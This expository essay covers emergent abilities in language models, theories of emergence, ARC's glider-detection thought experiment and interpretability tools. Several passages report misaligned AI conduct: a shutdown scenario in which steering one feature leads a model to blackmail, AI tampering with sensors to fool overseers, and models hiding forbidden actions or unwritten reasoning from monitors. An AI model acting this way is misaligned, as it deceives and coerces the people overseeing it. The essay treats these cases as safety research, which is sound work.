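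We can apply the same reasoning to GPT-3's addition. If an answer consists of three digits that are right or wrong independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. The last gain is still the largest, but it also comes with by far the largest increase in model size. The share of correct digits rises by roughly 19 points per doubling of model size up to 13 billion parameters, and by roughly 13 points per doubling after that. This rough calculation is compatible with steady improvement.

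Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, because a model scores 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, one for exact answers and one for multiple choice. That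 figure would be stronger evidence if it were compared with how often researchers use those two methods in general. Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss, because they made apparently emergent abilities appear in small image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

Their formula assumes that errors in different tokens are independent. They accept that this is not true, and *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives reasons to think the errors are correlated. If errors tend to occur together, perfect answers are more common than the formula predicts and the curve is less steep. In the extreme case, where the tokens are either all right or all wrong, the score equals *p*.

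### Replies to the argument

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved with model size even among small models that scored no better than chance. But they pointed out that nobody could use this improvement to predict the size at which scores would rise sharply.

Partial credit can also hide a failure. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, by Leonardo Berti, Flavio Giorgi and Gjergji Kasneci, gives the example of a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and gets 2,724 instead of 9,724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use a model that gets only most of the digits right, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the skill behind it grew steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument explains many such jumps, but it doesn't show that they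 are unimportant.

Other jumps in scores remain even when answers receive partial credit. Berti and colleagues cite the examples of modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, French-to-English translation and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a more systematic test of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on twelve tasks, repeated during training. On four of the tasks, which covered exam questions and school mathematics, performance stayed at chance until the model's loss fell below a certain value. On the exam questions, the turning point also appeared in the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. The paper therefore proposes calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, whatever their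 size.

Later work counts against using loss as a general guide to ability, because models that learned from different text can have similar losses but different abilities. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on another language, with and without some English text mixed in. The two versions ended up almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version trained with English improved by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain.

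Limited capacity is one possible reason for a threshold. Gu and colleagues, whose work the same survey summarises, trained models on web pages mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after thousands of exposures to each fact. Above it, the model learned them, and the loss also changed sharply. Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a store of limited capacity. Training uses that capacity where it reduces the loss most, so the model does not store rare facts until it is large enough or the facts are common enough.

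### The same model, trained many times

A number called the seed fixes a model's random starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two models with the same design and data but different seeds can turn out differently. Most graphs of ability against model size show only one training run at each size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums well and the others mostly failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

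Suppose, for example, that every training run scores either 0 or 90 per cent, and that the chance of scoring 90 per cent is 30 per cent at one model size and 60 per cent at the next. The average score rises from 27 to 54 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a jump, no change or a decline, depending on luck.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether harsh marking had created the clusters by replacing exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The clusters remained. They also found a real minimum size, because no model learned to handle the longer sums with fewer than three layers, or with only one of the parallel units called attention heads in each layer. But most runs just above the minimum still failed, so most graphs would put the threshold too high.

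Training large models hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the team used a version of Qwen2.5, an existing language model, with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, and each time trained it again on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while another group scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The two groups also appeared as clusters in the loss, and a statistical test put the probability of a single cluster producing such a pattern by chance below one in a thousand. Models with three times as many parameters all learned the format from the same mixture.

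This is good evidence that some jumps are real for individual models, but it comes from small networks and partly reset ones. Much of the Qwen result also reflects learning to answer in the right format, a much simpler ability than reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues' findings may also explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed more than 5,700 entries from public rankings of language models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. A curve through thousands of different models can be smooth even if each family of models improved in jumps, just as the average in the simplified example rises gradually while individual runs jump.

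### How far ahead can researchers see?

Overall progress has been fairly steady. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Two months later, a new model raised the record from 169 to 174, which was only a few months ahead of the trend.

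Individual abilities are much harder to foresee. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, performance got worse with size, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret. Better measures help, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* concludes that reliable prediction remains a challenge even with them.

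Capabilities are hard to foresee partly because developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains that this extra training can greatly change what a model can do, so models that used similar amounts of computation differ widely. Its method estimates a boundary near the top of the range of scores that models with a given amount of computation reach, rather than predicting a single score.

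Some researchers have tried to predict the point at which a particular ability will appear. The method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) is to coach models that are still too small to do the task:

1. Train several small models further on examples of the task. The ability then appears at a smaller size than it otherwise would.
2. Repeat this with different numbers of examples, and record how far the point of emergence moves.
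3. Fit a curve to the results and extend it to the case with almost no extra examples, which gives a prediction for ordinary models.

At best, this method predicted the point of emergence for models trained with up to four times as much computation as those in the experiment. That range is useful but short. By Wei and colleagues' figures, the GPT-3 model that got 80 per cent of its sums right took about 13 times as much computation to train as the one that got 8 per cent. Snell and colleagues, who developed the method, don't know why coaching moves the threshold, and warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

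Another method, by Wu and Lo, sorts a test's questions by difficulty and fits separate curves to the easy and hard ones. Berti and colleagues explain that as models grow, scores on hard questions can fall before they rise, while scores on easy ones rise, dip and rise again. The two trends cancel out for a while, so the total score seems flat until both are rising. The separate curves predicted the later jump better than a single S-shaped curve did. The method has mostly been tried on multiple-choice tests, and it needs earlier results to sort the questions.

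The most ambitious forecasts use signals from inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. The loss gives little warning before these heads form, so the researchers tracked an internal precursor and used it to forecast, separately for each seed, when the heads would appear. Each forecast was a range, and the ranges contained the true time about as often as they were supposed to. To measure false alarms, the researchers also ran training in which they had made the ability impossible to learn. The method passed a final test whose pass mark they had fixed in advance. However, an induction head is a simple mechanism that researchers already knew how to recognise, and nobody has an equivalent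 precursor for most of the abilities that people care about.

All these methods need someone to name the ability first, so they give no warning about abilities for which there is no test. Ganguli and colleagues stress that a language model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until a user happens to ask for it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

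### Five conditions for emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that the debate about jumps in test scores focuses on the wrong evidence. In their view, a system has an emergent property only if its behaviour can be predicted from a coarse-grained description, one with far fewer variables. For a language model, those variables must describe something inside the network and predict its behaviour well enough that we can ignore the individual weights. A test score can't show that such variables exist, whether it rises smoothly or suddenly.

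They list five conditions and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same general kind leads to a new internal organisation with a short description. A higher score in a larger model doesn't show that its organisation has changed.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description. A single number, the temperature, controls the freezing of water. The "size" of a language model stands for billions of interdependent weights and a vast collection of text, so the comparison is loose.
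3. **Compression.** The network forms a compressed internal model of its data, and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases.** The network finds a small set of building blocks that it can combine to represent a great many things, much as an alphabet can spell any word.
5. **Generalisation.** What the network learned from one task also works on tasks of a different kind. This is hard to establish when outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

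The result that Krakauer and colleagues find most persuasive comes from Guth and Ménard, who studied a type of network used mainly for images. As such a network grows, its error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of the weights changed form at the peak, which suggests that the network had reorganised itself. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability. The error pattern alone proves little, because ordinary curve-fitting can produce it too.

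In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They identified features, or patterns of internal activity, that corresponded to concepts such as economic growth or Newton's laws. Fewer than 5 per cent of these features were active in the models with up to 160 million parameters, compared with about 95 per cent in the model with 410 million.

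The method may make this internal change look more sudden than it is. Sawmya and colleagues found the features in the largest model and then rotated the activity of each smaller model to match it as closely as possible, so a small model that represented the same concepts differently would seem to lack them. A model may also have the concepts without being able to use them. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. Ganguli and colleagues report that models from another family, Google DeepMind's Gopher, scored little better than chance on MMLU until they had more than 6 billion parameters.

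A study by Yang and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe, comes closer to meeting the five conditions because it explains an ability, although only a narrow one, with a short description of the network's internal workings. The ability is continuing abstract patterns such as ABA, whatever words stand for A and B. Early parts of the network turned the words into abstract symbols, middle parts predicted the next symbol, and later parts turned that symbol back into a word. From the network's internal activity, a simple program could tell A from B with more than 98 per cent accuracy, even for words that were not in its training data. The same three stages appeared in three families of models, but GPT-2, an older and smaller family, lacked a robust version of the first stage and did badly on the task.

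### The network that learned Othello

Othello is a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. Li and colleagues trained a network called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves, and it learned to predict which moves would be legal next. The network was never given the rules or a picture of the board, but the researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity.

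If the network uses this representation, it is a good example of coarse-graining. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and the position, together with whose turn it is, determines the legal moves. The board can therefore replace the game's whole history, and each new move changes it by a fixed rule. Size played no part in this result, so it is a different kind of emergence from the one Wei and colleagues described.

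Krakauer and colleagues treat OthelloGPT as a possible case of their third condition, compression, but say we can't yet be certain that its capability is truly emergent. They mention a later study's claim that the network's model of the board was really a large "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb rather than one compact description. They also think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on its internal board to predict legal moves. Researchers might be able to read the board from the network's activity even if it has little effect on the output.

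Their standard is demanding, but it requires the right kind of evidence. Without such a standard, anyone surprised by a network's performance could call it emergent. The standard leaves most cases undecided because, as Berti and colleagues note, researchers haven't tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list this way.

### Emergent intelligence and the proofs of 2026

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as the internal use of coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems. People do this by analogy, as when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator is very capable but not intelligent in this sense, because it can't adapt its procedures to new purposes. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues saw little reason to expect intelligence from language models,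 and contrasted a gifted mathematician with "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators".

Since then, AI systems have settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. OpenAI's announcement *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presented its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that uses a counterexample to answer the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Computer proof checkers have confirmed both results.

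These results answer one part of the doubt, Krakauer and colleagues' worry that apparent abilities might depend on memorised examples or on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems. No model can have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved, and a proof checker would reject a shortcut that only resembles reasoning. The comparison with calculators is also much less convincing now, because nobody had a procedure for these problems that a machine could carry out.

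The doubt is also about how the models reached their results. Krakauer and colleagues point out that any elegant method has a brute-force alternative that does the same job, and they reserve "intelligence" for solutions that take little effort and few concepts. A network might find a short proof by using a few powerful ideas or by searching through an enormous number of poor ones, and the text of the proof would be the same. Only studying the network's internal workings could show which method it used. The proofs therefore don't settle whether the models are intelligent by Krakauer and colleagues' definition, though someone who defines intelligence by what a system can achieve will think they do.

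### An opposing account

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends a much broader use of "emergent". He agrees that a jump in a score is a poor definition. If people had only ever built very large models, he argues, they would never have seen a small model fail, so no ability would count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition. The models would still have the same abilities, produced in the same way.

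Havlík considers an ability emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of single neurons. He compares networks to cellular automata and borrows Bedau's idea of weak emergence, in which large-scale behaviour can be derived only by simulation. The equivalent for a network is to train it and see what it can do. He also cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected the trained network as much as choosing new values for all of them.

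He therefore looks for nearly the opposite of what Krakauer and colleagues look for. They require a short description that makes the details unnecessary, whereas he doubts that a detailed account of the neurons could ever yield one. Dennett and Bedau disagree about gliders in the same way.

*Emergence*, a review by the physicist McKenzie (2025), gives Havlík's account some support. McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack. By that definition, three-digit addition is emergent in any network that can do it, since no single neuron can add, whether or not the ability arrived suddenly. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

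But almost everything a network does then counts as emergent, so the word no longer distinguishes the abilities that might surprise developers. Havlík's stronger claim, that these abilities can't be derived in advance, is unproven. Sensitivity to the starting weights doesn't prove it, because two networks can have the same abilities despite very different final weights. The forecasts of induction heads count against it in at least one simple case, since the researchers used measurements from earlier in a training run to predict when the heads would appear in that run.

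## How could one find a glider without knowing the rules?

One could train a model to predict the readings of sensors on the grid, then search inside the model for the reason that certain readings occur together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, worked through this idea as a thought experiment in Life. It is still a proposal, and researchers looking for the counterparts of gliders in real neural networks use other methods.

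### Two sensors on a diagonal

Imagine scientists who watch a Life grid without knowing Conway's rule. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires whenever its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1 per cent of steps.

If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent of steps, which is 0.0001 per cent. This happens on 0.01 per cent of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider. They are right, because a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps and so takes 100 steps to travel 25 cells. But they don't know that it consists of five live cells, or even that there is a grid.

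They then train a model on a large collection of readings until it generates readings much like the real ones. Suppose the model works by simulating Life. It fills a large grid at random, with 10 per cent of the cells alive, runs Conway's rule for 1,000 steps and outputs what happened at A and B. Its output has the same surprising number of A-then-B events, so the cause must be somewhere in its calculations. The scientists can inspect all of these calculations, but none is labelled "glider".

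ARC used Life because it is much simpler than physics. ARC is ultimately concerned with an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. If the system predicts that a camera will show a safe person, people would want to know whether the person will actually be safe or whether something will have tampered with the camera.

### Explaining the correlation

Running the model many times would show how often B follows A, but not why. ARC looks instead for a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity from explicit reasons without proving anything. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the principle behind such arguments, which is to treat two events as unrelated until we find a reason to think otherwise, and then correct the estimate.

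The simplest argument treats all cells as independent. By the earlier formula for independent cells, the share of live cells falls from 10 per cent to about 4.8 per cent after one step, 0.7 per cent after two and 0.003 per cent after three. This decline is much too fast, because the argument ignores ash. The bigger problem for the scientists is that the argument also treats the two cells under the sensors as independent, so it predicts no more A-then-B events than chance would produce.

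A better argument adds a specific chain of events:

1. A glider forms by chance in the starting grid, in a place from which it will cross A.
2. Nothing gets in its way, so it crosses B 100 steps later.

ARC estimates that this would make B fire 100 steps after A on about 0.004 per cent of steps. A rough count gives a similar figure. A glider can make A fire with any of its five live cells, in any of its four stages, so there are 20 possible starting arrangements. Each needs five particular cells to be alive, which has a chance of one in 100,000. Cells around the glider must also be dead. If about 15 of them matter, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being dead, the chance falls to about a fifth of that. Multiplying 20 by 0.00001 and by 0.2 gives 0.00004, or 0.004 per cent.

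The new estimate is 40 times the one for independent sensors but still less than half the true rate. ARC thinks a little more work would improve it.

### Turning the explanation into a detector

Anyone who read this argument could see what a glider is. But in a model with trillions of parameters, the argument might be too long for anyone to follow, so ARC wants a procedure that a computer could carry out. Given a single run in which B fired 100 steps after A, the computer checks whether the two events in the argument happened in that run, and attributes the firing to a glider only if they did. The scientists don't need to learn Conway's rule to use this procedure.

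Sometimes A and B fire for unrelated reasons, and a complete account of A-then-B events would include those coincidences, which make up about one in a hundred events at the rates above. The scientists can exclude them by explaining only the correlation, meaning the excess of A-then-B events over what chance would produce.

Other objects might also contribute to the correlation. ARC's example is the acorn, a small starting pattern that produces a lot of activity. Suppose that gliders explain 99.99 per cent of the correlation and acorns the other 0.01 per cent. The scientists could consider every argument that explains at least 99.9 per cent, and count an event as a glider only if all of those arguments account for it. An argument about gliders alone qualifies but doesn't account for events that acorns caused, so the detector rejects those events.

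The same test should reject deliberate imitations. If the sensors are made of Life cells, someone could build a machine in Life that sets them off in the order a glider would, convincing the scientists that one has gone by. Such machines account for a vanishingly small part of the correlation, so an argument can leave them out and still pass the test.

But the test may reject real gliders too. Every event has some irrelevant unusual feature, such as a rare combination of live cells far from either sensor. An argument that covers gliders only when this combination is absent still explains nearly all the correlation, but it doesn't account for that event. Since an argument like this could be made for any event, nothing would count as a glider. ARC hoped to find rules for heuristic arguments that forbid this kind of exception. Choosing the simplest argument might also work, but ARC was not pursuing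 that option.

A glider gun causes a different problem. Suppose a gun forms by chance and sends a stream of gliders across A and B. The scientists argue that gliders form in the random starting grid. These ones didn't, so the detector rejects them and ends up detecting unusual events rather than gliders. Labelled examples of gliders from guns would solve this, but the scientists may be unable to get any. Guns might appear only in worlds with a sophisticated AI, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool whoever does the labelling.

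ARC suggested treating the glider as the latest common cause of the two firings. For each new event, the scientists would look for arguments that explain the correlation in the training data, why A fired this time, and why B did. ARC hoped that any such argument would have to include the step "a glider that crosses A and meets no debris will reach B", which is true wherever the glider came from. This approach requires defining what a correlation means in a single case. ARC thought it could do so for one type of heuristic argument, but didn't know whether it could for others.

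ARC accepts an odd consequence of defining objects by their usual causes: an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry is not a strawberry, because it doesn't share the history that gives strawberries their colour, shape and flavour.

The proposal depends on a general method for distinguishing sound heuristic arguments from spurious ones. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues presented finding such a method as their main open problem, and a simple version they described proved inadequate. In 2025, ARC reorganised its work around the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would allow with the same amount of computation. Success would show that heuristic arguments capture something about how a network works, but the problems of guns and imitations would remain.

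### Features in a real network

The model in the thought experiment is easier to study than a language model because it contains a grid of cells in which a glider is a compact shape. In a neural network, the obvious parts to examine are the individual units, or neurons, but many of these respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

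Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own combination of neurons, so one neuron takes part in many features. This works if only a few features are active at any time, as we would expect in text, because most passages have nothing to do with Korean or citations.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the features. It takes the activations of a group of neurons as a list of numbers, *x*, and rebuilds that list from a few items in a large dictionary:

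*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a feature's direction, meaning its particular combination of neurons, and each *f* is how active that feature is. The fixed list *b* is the same for every input. The autoencoder calculates the *f*s from *x* with a single layer of units, and training adjusts the directions and the units to reduce

(squared error in rebuilding *x*) + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

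The second term penalises activity, with a weight of *λ*. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 4, and there are three possible directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7*λ*. We can also rebuild it exactly as 5 of the third direction alone, with a penalty of only 5*λ*, so the second term favours the explanation with one active feature.

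Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with a single layer of 512 such neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. A person or another language model can then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

The autoencoder only produces candidate features. It is trained to rebuild activations with few active parts, which doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses those parts. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description, much as philosophers argue about whether gliders are real. They say that in a useful set of features, we can describe when each feature is active, the effects of changing it match that description, and the features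 together account for a good part of what the layer does.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

The second requirement gives researchers a practical test. They predict what a feature does, raise or lower its activity while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as predicted. The autoencoder's training doesn't use the features' effects on the output, so those effects are independent evidence.

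A feature can fail this test even when its description looks right. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model asked to name the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active features seem to mean "green", since both respond to text about the colour and make green-related words more likely. Suppressing one of them changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other does nothing.

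The researchers then looked at which later features each of the two strengthens or weakens. The one with no effect connects mainly to features for hex codes, which are six-character codes that computers use for colours. If it represents green as a code, it should affect the answer to a question about codes. When they asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed the feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is stronger evidence than the first result because the researchers predicted where the feature should have an effect before they tested it.

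They went on to measure how far descriptions can be trusted in general. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given question. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means that it put the right feature first every time, and guessing would give 0.5 on average:

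| What Claude saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| The passages, plus the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual descriptions, Claude did barely better than guessing. The experiment was small, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The test was also deliberately hard, because the features in each group looked alike. Still, a label based on what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does.

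The difference can matter for safety. In one test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 plays an assistant that learns it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. It normally refuses. Several of its features seemed to be about desperation. Strengthening one of them made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. That one feature was connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it.

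### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An autoencoder can also find convincing features in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
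- a model with random values in place of all its weights, drawn so that each block of weights kept its original average and spread;
- the same, except that it kept the trained tables that turn tokens into numbers and back;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers every time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

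For each version, they trained autoencoders on the activations of individual layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 features for every number in the layer's activation vector, but only 32 features could be active at once. They then picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. Using that description, the model then judged whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that had activated the feature. Features scored higher when these judgements were more accurate.

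In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Common measures of how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations were also similar for the trained and random versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The scores therefore became less informative in bigger models, which people most want to understand.

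A random network can score well because it still responds consistently to its input. The same word produces similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a feature that is active only on "Tuesday" is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve, or perhaps amplify, the sparse structure of the text. On this view, the autoencoder correctly describes what the network does, but none of that behavior was learned.

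The trained and random models differed in how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. Features can therefore score highly even if they only recognise words.

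Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and also measure how abstract the features are. Running the analysis on a randomised copy takes little compute compared with training a language model, and without that comparison a high score means little. Autoencoders can still be useful. An earlier study of networks trained on chess games, which Heap and colleagues cite, found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

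Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the problem goes well beyond autoencoders. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance. According to Méloux and colleagues, even causal analyses, which change parts of a network, can give plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. The hex-code experiment is a small example of such a test, since the two accounts of the feature predicted different results.

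### Do networks need untangling?

Some researchers now doubt that autoencoders are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons with several jobs, and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. By contrast, the typical neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

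Cammarata thinks many neurons come to detect apparently unrelated things because what they respond to gradually expands. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mixture.

He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activity and on what counts as a single job. They also describe only what activates a neuron, which can reveal little about its effects, as the "green" features show. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a Goodfire result that does concern effects. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations from one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent, so the model's output at any moment depends mostly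 on relatively few neurons.

According to the same reply, researchers wanted interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. ARC's detector could work on every ordinary glider and then fail on those from a gun. Similarly, a neuron that has one clear function on ordinary text might do something else on unusual text, and checks on ordinary text can't rule this out.

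### Partial tools in 2026

The largest research teams have scaled back the aim of explaining a whole network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and began choosing problems for their direct value to safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

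Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so this check may become less reliable. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

Translating a network's activity into ordinary language has proved easier than giving a complete account of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, which encourages descriptions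 that contain the relevant information.

The researchers tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6, which had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote its second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme and that the description reflected the plan. The failures and some garbled second lines suggest that the edit captured only part of the plan.

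The tool also helped to trace why early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check important findings by other methods. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

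One narrower tool is an improved "lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. It shows which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation, including intermediate results that never appear in its answer. Like the scientists with their two sensors, its users can learn that something is present without fully understanding the process that produced it.

### The case for large-scale laws

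Anthropic's new priorities still focus on what happens inside a particular model on a particular occasion. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* proposes looking for general laws instead. It compares the study of features and circuits, which are networks of connected features, to biology, where the lists of species and chemical pathways keep growing. Autoencoders can produce millions of features, which can combine into an enormous number of circuits, so the explanation may become as unwieldy as the network.

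The alternative is to find simple large-scale laws for networks, like the laws of thermodynamics for gases. The essay describes early signs that such laws exist. Different networks seem to follow similar paths as they train, and a simple mathematical transformation can often match the internal representations of one network with those of another. These findings suggest that networks have much in common, but they don't yet provide a law that predicts what a network will do. According to the essay, this approach might not give engineers anything they can use directly.

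In a comment on the essay, one reader objects that safety failures are often very specific. If a single rhyming sentence can make a model ignore its safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of parameters will not reveal it. The same is true of Life, where a settled random grid of a million cells has about 28,700 live ones and a glider adds five. The density of live cells follows a simple statistical law, but we can't use it to tell whether a glider is about to reach sensor B.

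The essay's author replied that features and circuits are still useful, and that a general law could guide research without being precise. For example, the second law of thermodynamics isn't enough to design an engine, but it rules out perpetual motion.

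## What happens when neural networks are trained on Life?

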